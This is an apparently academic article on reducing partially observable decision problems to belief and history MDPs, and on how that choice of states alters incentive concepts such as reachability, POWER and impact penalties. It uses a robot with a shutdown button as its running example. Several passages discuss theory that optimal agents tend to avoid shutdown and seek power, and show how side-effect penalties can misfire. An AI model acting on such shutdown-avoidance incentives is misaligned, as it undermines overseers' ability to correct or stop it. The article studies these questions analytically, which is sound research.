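# Belief and history reductions to Markov decision processes, and which incentive concepts survive them

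## Markov states, partial observation and the incentive concepts in question

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment it only partly controls. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent takes an action in its current state, collects a reward and moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking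 that action in that state.

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the charge is low) go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching brings in the most cans, but a search that starts on a high charge may leave the charge low, and one that starts on a low charge may drain the battery. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

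A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it assigns one action to each state: search when high, recharge when low. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected sum of the rewards it will collect, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. There is another way to read this number, which Kaelbling and colleagues mention: it is the expected plain total for an agent whose run ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy attains from s, and it satisfies the equation

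V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In a finite MDP with discounting, a single policy attains the optimal value from every state at once, and that policy looks at nothing except the current state. An agent with a perfect memory of its past would do no better.

### The Markov property and two ways it fails

Memory is useless in an MDP because, given the current state and action, the next state and the reward do not depend on anything that happened earlier. This is the Markov property. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats it as a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state", so the state has to include any information about the past that affects the future.

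The can-collecting robot shows why that is the better reading. In the textbook's version, a search on a high charge leaves the charge high with a fixed probability, however many searches came before. Suppose instead that a full battery always stays high for four searches and drops to low on the fifth. Then "high" is no longer a Markov state, because the chance of a drop depends on how many searches the robot has made since it last recharged. Adding that count to the state restores the Markov property without changing the battery.

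A deadline has the same effect. An agent with ten steps left will usually behave differently on its last step than on its first, so its best policy depends on the time remaining as well as the state, unless the modeller includes the time remaining in the state.

The property can fail for an agent that cannot see the environment's state, even when that state is Markov. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this situation. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and a function giving the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. The state that the agent cannot see is called the latent state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot reacts only to what it currently sees, it must do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach". Its earlier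 actions and observations help because they are evidence about where it is.

In other cases nothing is hidden, but the modeller has left relevant information about the past out of the state. A lock may open only after the right three keys are used in the right order, so the effect of the third key depends on the first two. The reward can also depend on the past when the dynamics do not. For example, a courier may earn a fee for arriving at an address only if it has already picked up the parcel.

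The general remedy for both problems is to enlarge the state. The new state can be the agent's action-observation history, which is the full sequence of its past actions and observations. If the modeller knows the POMDP, it can instead be the belief state, which is the probability distribution over latent states given that history. Either one restores the Markov property and leaves the optimal value unchanged, but many histories can lead to the same belief. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) gives a practical example. An agent built on a language model typically receives a text log of its past actions and observations, so its policy maps histories to actions, and two logs that warrant the same belief can still produce different behaviour because their wording differs.

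### What an incentive concept is

A planner looks for a good policy given a reward function, while researchers who study incentives ask what good policies would do, often before anyone has built the system. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) asks whether an optimal policy will depend on a sensitive attribute and whether it will try to influence an important variable. In one example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The designers want it to fit the posts to the user's interests, but not to polarise the user's opinions so that the clicks become easier to predict. Whether the system has a reason to polarise the user's opinions depends on how posts, opinions and clicks affect one another, and on what it earns reward for.

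An incentive concept is a claim about what an agent has reason to bring about, given its environment and a class of goals. The class may contain a single goal, such as getting clicks, or a very large number of them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and ask which of two actions is optimal for more of the shuffled versions. The tendency of most goals in a class to favour the same kind of action is usually called instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues take an example from earlier work on Atari games, where staying alive helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who only wants to see something new.

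Claims of this sort are easy to overstate. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) says an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if it can influence that variable, because incentives should predict behaviour. An agent might do better if it could set the weather, but that doesn't help predict what it will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the step from "this would help realise most goals" to "agents will pursue this", which many statements of instrumental convergence assume or argue for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal, but proves that no such goal ranks every pair of options an agent might face. Turner and colleagues themselves prove results only about optimal policies and leave trained systems to later work. All of these limits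 take the list of states as given. If that list was a free choice, an incentive concept can go wrong before these limits apply.

The simplest of the incentive concepts is reachability, the highest probability with which any policy gets the agent from one state to another, sometimes discounted for delay. An action is irreversible if the agent cannot then return to the state it was in.

Visitation is the share of time a policy spends in each state, again possibly discounted. If rewards depend only on the state, these shares determine how well a policy does, so the set of attainable shares fully describes the agent's options.

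Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's next few actions can determine a later variable, such as its position. An agent with ten buttons that all do the same thing has zero empowerment.

Turner and colleagues use POWER to measure an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It is roughly how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that this often means avoiding shutdown.

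The value of information is how much more reward an agent could attain by knowing something before it decides. A POMDP has no separate category of information-gathering actions because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, in general every action both changes the world and gives the agent information.

Designers subtract an impact penalty from the reward to discourage side effects. The penalty grows with the difference between the world after the agent's action and the world as it would otherwise have been. When designers measure this difference by what remains reachable or attainable, as they often do, any problem with those notions also affects the penalty.

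Deference to shutdown means that the agent lets people switch it off without resisting or steering their decision. The standard reason to doubt that an agent will defer by default is that survival can serve even a modest goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

### A robot, a button and a panel

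A small example illustrates all of these concepts. A robot is in room A, in room B, or off (written D). A hidden bit w, which is 0 or 1 with even odds and never changes, determines whether a button in room A works. The robot has three actions: *go*, *wait* and *act*. *Go* moves it to the other room, and *wait* leaves it where it is. In room A, *act* presses the button, which switches the robot off permanently if w = 1 and does nothing if w = 0. In room B, *act* reads a panel that shows w. The robot always sees where it is. Once it is off, in the model, it still chooses an action at every step, but no action has any effect.

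The five latent states are (A, 0), (A, 1), (B, 0), (B, 1) and D. There is no off state with w = 0, because the button is then broken and the robot can't be switched off. The graph of latent states has two disconnected pieces, one for each value of w. In the piece where w = 0, *go* moves the robot between the rooms and the other actions leave it in place. The piece where w = 1 is the same except that pressing the button in A leads to D, which no arrow leaves. Every arrow has probability one, so the only randomness is in the initial draw of w.

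The robot does not see w, though, so its belief describes its situation better. A½ means that the robot is in A and does not know w, A0 that it is in A and knows w is 0, and A1 that it is in A and knows w is 1. B½, B0 and B1 are the same for B. The robot starts at A½, and the table shows where each action takes it.

| Belief state | go | wait | act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A½ | B½ | A½ | D or A0, even odds |
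| B½ | A½ | B½ | B0 or B1, even odds |
| A0 | B0 | A0 | A0 |
| B0 | A0 | B0 | B0 |
| A1 | B1 | A1 | D |
| B1 | A1 | B1 | B1 |
| D | D | D | D |

That makes seven belief states. Infinitely many other beliefs are possible, such as being in A and 73% sure that w = 1, but no sequence of actions produces them from A½. The graph now branches by chance in two places. Pressing the button at A½ either switches the robot off or shows it that the button is broken, and reading the panel at B½ reveals w without the risk of being switched off. No arrow leads from the lower five rows back to A½ or B½, since the robot does not forget what it has learned.

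The number of histories grows much faster. There is one before the first step, the empty history, and there are four after it: the robot went and is in B, waited and is in A, pressed and is still in A, or pressed and is off. The robot observes room A at the end of two of these, but it learns that w = 0 only if it pressed, so a history has to include actions as well as observations.

From then on, a history in which w is still unknown has four continuations, one each for *go* and *wait* and two for *act*. A history in which the robot knows w or is off has three, one per action. Two of the four histories after one step leave w unknown, so there are 2 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 14 histories after two steps. Four of those 14 leave w unknown, so there are 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46 after three. In general, there are 2 × 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ histories after n steps, which is 117,074 after ten. No history ever occurs twice, because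 each step makes the record longer. Even when the robot is switched off and nothing in the flat changes, its record keeps branching three ways at every step.

Whether the modeller tracks the robot's beliefs or its histories does not affect which action is best. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in room A, and let γ be 0.9. Waiting in A forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Pressing the button once and then waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 5.5, because half the time the robot is off from the next step onwards. Both models give these values, so the robot should not press the button in either.

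Incentive concepts are more sensitive to how the states are described, because many of them depend on which states exist, which ones the agent can reach, and what a goal can reward. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for finite MDPs. They note that most real-world tasks are partially observable and leave that case to future work. The panel problem is partially observable, so a modeller who wants to apply such a theorem to it must first decide what counts as a state. If three descriptions of one problem have 5, 7 and infinitely many states, which statements about the agent's incentives depend on the description?

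## How histories and beliefs become Markov states

### The history MDP

The history construction works for any process in which an agent acts and observes, whether or not the process is Markov. Each action-observation history h is a state. If the agent takes action a at h and then observes o, it moves to the longer history (h, a, o). This move has probability P(o | h, a), and no other moves are possible. The reward for taking a at h is the expected reward E[R | h, a]. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning in partially observed systems* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) sets this up for a black box in which each observation and reward may depend on all past actions and random disturbances.

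The proof that this is an MDP is short. Let hₜ be the history after t steps. All earlier histories and actions are already part of hₜ, so conditioning on them again changes nothing:

P(hₜ₊₁ | h₀, a₀, …, hₜ, aₜ) = P(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

The same is true of the expected reward.

The probabilities P(o | h, a) must be the same for every policy. This holds if the agent chooses its actions using only h and perhaps some independent randomness. Suppose instead that a technician who knows w steers the robot and presses the button only when the button is broken. Then the press is evidence about w, and the robot switches off after a press at A½ with probability 0 instead of ½.

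The modeller also has to decide whether to include rewards in the history. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, includes them along with the actions and observations, while Subramanian and colleagues leave them out. The choice matters when rewards carry information. If the robot earned 1 for each step in room A only when w = 1, and it saw each reward, it could learn w from a single step in A without a trip to the panel. Leaving rewards out of the history assumes that the agent doesn't see them, or that they reveal nothing the observations don't.

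A policy for the history MDP assigns an action to each history, which is also what a policy with perfect memory does in the original process. In both settings the policy gives each history the same probability, and therefore collects the same expected reward. So every policy keeps its value, and the optimal value satisfies

V*(h) = max over a of [E[R | h, a] + γ Σ P(o | h, a) V*(h, a, o)],

where the sum runs over observations o.

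This looks like the equation for an ordinary MDP, but Hutter points out that in an ordinary MDP the same value can appear on both sides. For example, waiting in A0 leads back to A0, so the equation for V*(A0) refers to V*(A0), and one can solve for it. In the history MDP, the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left. No state is ever visited twice, so an agent can't learn about a state by counting what happened on earlier visits.

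The length of a history is the number of steps so far, so every state includes the time, and a reward function on histories can give reward for being in room A at step 7 and at no other step. Deleting the last action and observation from a history gives the only state that can come before it, so the graph is a tree. Two different routes therefore produce different histories, even if they lead the robot to the same room and the same belief.

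Policies on histories may be random, but randomness doesn't raise the optimal value. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain this with Kuhn's theorem from game theory. An agent with perfect recall that randomizes at each step does exactly as well as one that makes all its random choices at the start and then follows the resulting deterministic policy. The value of the random policy is thus an average over deterministic policies, and the best of those is at least as good as the average.

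### Bayes' rule and the belief MDP

Beliefs require a model. The modeller has to know the latent states, the transition function T, the starting probabilities and the observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to latent state s′. Given a belief b, an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule produces the next belief in two steps. The agent first predicts where the action has taken it:

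b̄(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over s.

It then weights each prediction by how well it fits the observation, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / P(o | b, a).

The denominator is the sum of O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) over all s′, which is the probability of observing o in the first place.

Suppose the robot has belief A½, which gives probability ½ each to (A, 0) and (A, 1), and it presses the button. Pressing leaves (A, 0) unchanged and turns (A, 1) into D, so the prediction is ½ on (A, 0) and ½ on D. The robot then sees that it is still in room A, which has probability 1 in (A, 0) and 0 in D. Multiplying the predicted probabilities by these values gives ½ and 0. Dividing by their sum, ½, gives probability 1 to (A, 0), so the new belief is A0.

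Both steps are necessary. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction by mistake, which gives wrong beliefs whenever actions can change the latent state. In the panel example, a robot that skipped the prediction would note that (A, 0) and (A, 1) are both consistent with seeing room A, and it would stay at even odds however many times it pressed the button and survived.

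The belief MDP takes beliefs as its states and keeps the actions. Taking a at b leads to the belief b′ with probability

τ(b, a, b′) = Σ P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over the observations o that turn b into b′. Two observations that lead to the same belief lead to the same state, so anything that distinguishes them drops out. The reward is the average of the latent rewards, weighted by the belief:

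ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a), or b·R for short.

If the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities, so ρ is the reward the agent should expect. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that ρ may look strange, since the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state.

Because the panel in the example is perfect, the robot never returns to A½ or B½ once it has learned w. Suppose instead that the panel shows the right value only 80% of the time, independently at each reading. A first reading of 1 in room B raises the robot's probability that w = 1 from ½ to 0.8. A second 1 would raise it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, but a 0 would return it to ½. The robot would then be at B½ again with a history two steps longer, so beliefs can recur, depending on the observations. A noisy panel also makes infinitely many beliefs reachable, since a longer run of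 identical readings always gives a more extreme probability.

### Why the belief is enough

By the sufficiency theorem, in a finite POMDP with a known model and a latent reward function, histories that give the same belief have the same optimal value, and some optimal policy depends only on the belief. Subramanian and colleagues credit the dynamic programme on beliefs to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström and a 1973 paper by Smallwood and Sondik. Kaelbling and colleagues then presented it to artificial intelligence researchers.

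The proof uses two facts. First, the belief after (h, a, o) depends on h only through b(h), the belief at h, because the update needs only the old belief, the action and the observation. Second, b(h) determines the expected reward and the probability of each observation after any action, because the past makes no difference once the latent state is given.

Suppose the agent takes a at h and acts optimally afterwards. Let δ be the largest gap, over all histories and actions, between the value of doing this and the corresponding value at b(h) in the belief MDP. The immediate rewards and the probabilities of the next observations agree, so any gap must come from the values one step later. Those differ by at most δ, and discounting multiplies the difference by γ. So δ ≤ γδ, and since γ < 1, δ = 0. Hutter gives this argument for any way of merging histories that leaves a Markov process.

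The theorem allows for optimal policies that depend on more of the history than the belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that any optimal policy must be expressible as a function of the belief along the paths it takes, which is too strong when actions tie. Suppose the robot is at A0 and gets a reward of 1 for every step in room A. Waiting and pressing the broken button are equally good, so an optimal policy may wait on even steps and press on odd ones, even though the belief is the same each time. This hardly matters for planning, but a claim about all optimal policies must cover the ones that break ties using irrelevant details of the past.

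### The optimal value is convex in the belief

The optimal value in a belief MDP is a convex function of the belief, which means that the optimal value at a mixture of two beliefs is at most the average of their optimal values, weighted as in the mixture.

To prove this, fix a plan π that tells the agent what to do after each sequence of actions and observations from now on. If the latent state is s, the plan has some value V^π(s). At belief b its value is Σ b(s) V^π(s), which is linear in b because the plan itself stays the same. Now let b = λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂ for some λ between 0 and 1. Then

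V^π(b) = λV^π(b₁) + (1 − λ)V^π(b₂) ≤ λV*(b₁) + (1 − λ)V*(b₂).

This is true of every plan, so it is true of the best one, and V*(b) ≤ λV*(b₁) + (1 − λ)V*(b₂).

With a finite number of steps left, there are only finitely many deterministic plans, which Kaelbling and colleagues draw as trees that branch on each observation. The optimal value is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, so it is piecewise linear.

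The panel problem gives an example with two such pieces. Let the robot earn 1 for each step it is off, ½ for each step in room B and nothing in room A, and let γ be 0.9. It starts in A and believes that w = 1 with probability p. One plan is to press the button immediately and, if nothing happens, go to B and stay there. This is worth 9 if the button works and 4.05 if it doesn't, so its value is 4.05 + 4.95p. Another plan is to go to B, read the panel, and come back to press the button only if w = 1. Its value is 4.5 + 2.916p, because it avoids wasting a step on a broken button but delays pressing a working one. No other plan does better than both of these, so V* is whichever line is higher. The lines cross at p ≈ 0.22. The robot should read the panel first if p is below this value and press the button immediately if p is above it.

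At even odds the optimal value is 6.525. If someone told the robot w before its first move, its expected value would be ½ × 4.5 + ½ × 9 = 6.75. The robot would therefore gain 0.225 from being told, and convexity guarantees that free information about the latent state never has negative value. Averaging over latent reward functions preserves convexity, so convexity will also matter for POWER.

### When beliefs are not enough

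A belief can leave out something that the reward depends on. The robot can reach A0 by pressing the broken button, or by going to B, reading a 0 and coming back. If the designer rewards time in room A only when the robot has never pressed the button, the two routes end in the same belief but lead to different future rewards, so no policy or value function on beliefs alone can represent the problem correctly. Adding one bit to the latent state, recording whether the robot has pressed the button, fixes this. The robot always knows this bit, so its belief about the enlarged state is its old belief together with the bit.

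The model may also be wrong or missing. Sinha and Mahajan stress that a learning agent that doesn't know T and O cannot compute its belief. The history MDP is still well defined, because its states are just records, but solving it also requires the probabilities P(o | h, a).

If part of the model is unknown, we can put it into the latent state and give it a prior probability. The panel example already does this, since w is a fact about how the button works. The agent then needs a good prior, because a bad one leads to bad predictions. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step in room A and wrongly starts 90% sure that the button is broken. It will value pressing once and then waiting at 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, while the true value at even odds is 5.5.

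Another difficulty arises when several agents have seen different things. Suppose a person in room B has read the panel and the robot in room A has not. If the person follows a fixed, known policy, the modeller can treat her as part of the environment and include her memory in the latent state, and the robot's belief is then sufficient. If both policies are still to be chosen, the robot's best action depends on what the person will do after each of her possible observations, and hers depends on the robot in the same way, so neither can choose the best action from a belief about w alone. Subramanian and colleagues extend their method to teams by working with the information that all members share.

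### Other ways to merge histories

The history MDP treats every history as a separate state, while the belief MDP merges histories that lead to the same belief about the latent state. Other constructions merge histories that agree on some other chosen set of quantities.

Subramanian and colleagues define an information state as a summary of the history that, together with the action, determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's next value. Dynamic programming on such a summary gives the same optimal value as dynamic programming on the full history. Sinha and Mahajan state this result for discounted problems with no final step. The full history and the belief are both information states, but there are often much smaller ones. For example, if a machine wears out between inspections, its condition just after the last inspection or repair and the time since then form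 an information state. The operator can keep track of both without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

An information state is only guaranteed to work for the reward function it was built for. Subramanian and colleagues show that a modeller can leave out a component of an MDP's state if it affects neither the reward nor the component on which the reward depends. A different reward function might depend on the omitted component, and it could not then be defined on the smaller model's state. The belief is safer because it works for every latent reward function. An incentive concept that averages over many goals needs a state that works for all of them.

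Predictive state representations replace beliefs about hidden states with predictions about future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent took those actions. For the test "press in room A and find yourself still in A", the prediction is ½ at A½, 1 at A0 and 0 at A1, so this one number distinguishes the three beliefs. In a finite POMDP with n latent states, at most n tests are enough to predict everything the agent could observe. But predictive states can be coarser than beliefs. If someone disconnected both the button and the panel, w would no longer affect any observation, so the predictions would not depend on it, although a latent reward function still could. Subramanian and colleagues note that such a representation predicts future observations but not necessarily rewards.

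A reward machine is a finite automaton used to handle rewards that depend on the past. It changes state when certain events occur, and the reward depends on both the automaton's state and what happens now. The bit that records whether the robot has pressed the button is a reward machine with two states. The three-key lock would need four states, for zero to three correct keys so far. Pairing the automaton's state with the latent state makes the reward Markov.

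Sinha and Mahajan point out that the simplest summary, a window of the last few observations and actions, is generally not an information state. After waiting six steps, a robot that remembers only its last five will have forgotten what the panel showed, although w still determines what the button does. Chattopadhayay and Halder mention a similar loss in language-model agents, whose logs can grow longer than the model can read. Familiar facts about MDPs stop holding when the summary is not Markov. For example, Sinha and Mahajan show that the best policy on such a summary may have to change over time or randomise.

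Subramanian and colleagues call a summary an approximate information state if it meets the two conditions up to a small error. They prove a bound on the value an agent loses by planning with such a summary. The agent can learn the summary from data. Hutter drops the requirement that the merged process be even approximately Markov. He shows that histories can be merged with only a bounded error if each action's optimal value is nearly the same in all of them. The number of states needed then has an upper limit that depends only on the number of actions, the discount factor and the desired accuracy.

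| State | What the histories in one state have in common |
|---|---|
| Full history | Every past action and observation |
| Belief | The probability of each latent state |
| Predictive state | The probability of every future test |
| Belief with a reward machine | The probability of each latent state, and the automaton's state |
| Information state | The expected reward of each action, and the chances of each next information state |
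| Hutter's coarsest grouping | The optimal value of each action, up to a small error |

Hutter's grouping gives a planner with one goal very few states to consider, but it is poorly suited to studying incentives. It can put two histories in the same state because their values happen to coincide, even if the robot is off in one and running in the other.

### How hard the reduced problems are

Neither reduction makes a hard problem easy. A plan tree for the robot must specify an action after each of five possible observations: room A, room B, off, room B with the panel showing 0, and room B with the panel showing 1. With three actions, there are 3⁶ = 729 trees for two steps and 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, for three. Most of these trees are useless, partly because many of their branches can never occur. Kaelbling and colleagues find that few trees usually matter for the optimal value, but no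 known shortcut works in the worst case.

Chattopadhayay and Halder summarise the general results. Finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is finite, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. When there is no last step, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm is guaranteed to give the exact answer in every case.

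Discounting still allows an approximate answer in principle. If every reward has absolute value at most 1, the rewards after the first n steps contribute at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so a planner can choose n large enough to make them negligible and solve the finite problem. The panel example avoids these difficulties because only seven beliefs are reachable from A½. Larger problems seldom avoid them, and a theorem about optimal policies may then describe behaviour that no practical planner can compute.

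### What stays the same and what changes

Both reductions preserve the optimal value. In the history MDP, every policy with perfect memory also produces the same outcome lottery (the probability distribution over some chosen set of outcomes) as before the reduction.

Policies that depend only on the current belief can produce fewer lotteries than policies that depend on the full history. The robot's belief stays at A½ while it waits, so a deterministic policy on beliefs can't make it wait exactly three times and then press the button. To do that, the robot has to count its waits. With a latent reward function it never has a reason to count, but a comparison of everything it could do has to include policies that count.

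The state graph changes in structure as well as size. A robot that waits in room A returns to the same state in the latent and belief descriptions, but never in the history description.

The symmetries also differ between descriptions. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, and if necessary the actions, that preserves all transition probabilities. In the latent graph, swapping (A, 0) and (B, 0) is a symmetry, because with a broken button the two rooms work the same way and no other state leads to either of them. Swapping A0 and B0 in the belief graph is not a symmetry, because pressing the button at A½ can lead to A0 but not to B0. In fact, the seven belief states have no symmetry except the one that leaves everything in place. The history tree has infinitely many symmetries. For instance, once the robot is off, its three actions lead to three identical branches, any two of which can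 be swapped. Turner and colleagues base their theorems on symmetries of this kind, so changing the description also changes which theorems apply.

The meaning of a "random reward function on states" also depends on which states are used. On latent states, it consists of five random numbers, the rewards at A0, A1, B0, B1 and D, and the rewards at A½ and B½ are averages of these. If the modeller instead draws an independent number for each of the seven belief states, some reward functions will reward the robot for not knowing w, which no latent reward function can do. Drawing an independent number for every history also allows reward functions that reward the robot for having waited before it went to B rather than after it came back.

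### A test for incentive concepts

None of the works above gives a general test of which incentive concepts survive these changes, but one follows from the construction of the history MDP. Let Ω be a set of outcomes, chosen before the description of the states. An outcome can be anything that the full course of events determines, such as whether the robot is off at step 10, or the whole sequence of rooms it passes through. For each history h, let L(h) be the set of lotteries over Ω that policies can bring about from h onwards, and let L(h, a) be the set they can bring about if the agent takes action a first. The history reduction doesn't affect an incentive concept that depends only on these sets and on goals defined on Ω.

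A policy with perfect memory in the original problem and a policy in the history MDP are the same function from histories to actions, and they give every history the same probability. The reduction doesn't change the process, so the probability of each outcome given the complete history stays the same. L(h) and L(h, a) are therefore unchanged, as is any quantity that depends only on them and on the goals.

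The proof is nearly a tautology, and the harder part is fixing the set of outcomes Ω beforehand. If Ω is defined as "the state of the model at step 10", it has at most five elements in the latent description and 117,074 in the history description, so the test can't show that a claim about Ω survives the change of description. A claim about most reward functions on states has the same problem. A claim about most goals on a fixed Ω passes the test, provided that the modeller also fixes the probability distribution over those goals.

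The agent must have the same information and memory on both sides of the comparison. An agent that sees w can press the button on its first step exactly when the button works, but the robot at A½ can't. A policy that reacts only to the current room can't carry out a plan that depends on what the panel showed earlier. If the modeller compares such policies with policies on histories, any difference may come from the added memory rather than the new states.

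The test also applies to the belief MDP if outcomes depend only on current and future latent states and actions, and if policies may still use memory. Two histories with the same belief then have the same attainable lotteries, because the agent can follow the same plans from either one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a concept that fails the test may still give the same answer in a particular problem. "What is the highest probability the robot can achieve of being off at step 10?" passes, and from A½ the answer is ½ in every description that leaves the robot's information unchanged. "Can the robot be in room A two steps from now?" also passes. "Can the robot return to its current state?" fails because the target is a state of the model, and in the history MDP the answer is always no.

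## Reachability and irreversibility

In the history MDP, the robot can never return to its current state, so every action, including waiting, is irreversible. This matters because some designers use reachability to decide how heavily to penalize an agent for changing its surroundings.

### The relative reachability penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want a robot to carry a box across a room without breaking the vases on its way, and they don't want to list every kind of damage in advance. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

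R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γᵣ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

At each step they subtract β·d(s; s′) from the reward. Here s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state that stands for how things would otherwise have been, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A simple choice for d is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′). But with this measure any irreversible change gets the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability is meant to fix that:

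d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't count.

A room with two vases has four states. When γᵣ = 1, the penalty for breaking the first vase is ½, because two states become unreachable: the one with both vases intact and the one with only the second vase broken. The penalty for breaking both vases is ¾, because three states become unreachable.

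The choice of baseline matters too. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent with discounted reachability collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. In their small gridworlds, relative reachability with this baseline avoided both behaviours. It also made the agent push a box aside instead of into a corner where the box would be stuck permanently, while unreachability failed that test with every baseline.

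### Every departure costs the same

One history can reach another only if the second continues the first. The agent must take the remaining actions in the longer history and receive the remaining observations, so the reachability is the product of those observations' probabilities, discounted for the number of steps. Two different histories of the same length have no continuation in common.

Suppose the environment is deterministic, the same |A| actions are always available, and the modeller stops the clock after a fixed number of steps so that the number of histories is finite. If the agent does anything other than the baseline action, it loses every history it could have reached from the baseline. With m steps left, the penalty is

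(1/|H|) Σ (|A|γᵣ)ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m,

where |H| is the number of histories. Nothing in this expression depends on what the agent did. Waving an arm costs as much as breaking a hundred vases, so the penalty has lost the sensitivity to magnitude that was the reason for introducing it.

The total loss is the same in a stochastic environment as in a deterministic one, because the probabilities of the possible observations after any given action add up to 1. For the panel problem with three steps and γᵣ = 1, there are 1 + 4 + 14 + 46 = 65 histories. Waiting on the first step would leave continuations whose reachabilities add up to 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. The penalty for going to room B is therefore 13/65, or 1/5. The penalty for pressing the button is the same, whether or not it switches the robot off. A robot that knew the button was broken would still receive this penalty for pressing it,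 although pressing and waiting would then have the same physical effect.

Any action other than waiting incurs a penalty of 4/65 on the second step and 1/65 on the third. The measure now penalizes acting at all, most heavily at the start. To account for delayed damage, such as when a vase placed on a belt breaks two steps later, Krakovna and colleagues let both the actual and the baseline state run on under inaction before comparing them. This makes no substantive difference in the history MDP, because the two records stay different however long they run. If there is no last step, the number of histories is infinite and the average is undefined.

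### Learning counted as damage

Beliefs can recur, so the belief MDP avoids this total collapse. The penalty still goes wrong, in a way that is easier to miss.

Suppose the robot is at B½ and reads the panel, which changes no latent state. Had it waited, it could have reached A½ and B½ with certainty, and each of the other five belief states with probability ½. (It can reach D, for instance, only if w = 1.) After reading the panel, it can never reach A½ or B½, but the other five still have probability ½ on average over the two possible readings. Compared with waiting, reading therefore lowers expected reachability by 1 for two of the seven beliefs and by 0 for the other five, an average of 2/7, while expected reachability over the latent states does not change.

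Pressing the button at A½ has an even chance of shutting the robot down permanently, and it lowers expected reachability over beliefs by 3/7. By this measure, reading a panel does two thirds as much damage as pressing the button.

These figures average over the possible results before comparing with the baseline. The formula of Krakovna and colleagues instead compares each realised state with the baseline and discards gains before averaging, which makes the penalty for reading larger. If the panel shows 0, the robot loses A½, B½ and its half chance of each of A1, B1 and D, for a total loss of 3.5/7. Its improved access to A0 and B0 doesn't count. If the panel shows 1, the loss is 3/7, so the average is 13/28, or about 0.46.

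Using latent states as the targets doesn't remove this effect if the robot still can't see w and the modeller compares each result separately.

| How the modeller measures the loss | Reading at B½ | Pressing at A½ |
|---|---|---|
| Over beliefs, averaging results first | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| Over beliefs, each result separately | 13/28 | 15/28 |
| Over latent states, w hidden, averaging first | 0 | 1/5 |
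| Over latent states, w hidden, each result separately | 1/4 | 7/20 |
| Over latent states, w visible | 0 | 1/5 |

In the fourth row, a reading of 0 counts as a loss because the robot learns that it can't be switched off, even though this was already true before the reading. Averaging first removes that error, but some real gambles then don't count as losses. For example, if a half-working lift gets the robot upstairs with probability ½, an action equally likely to repair or ruin the lift counts as no loss.

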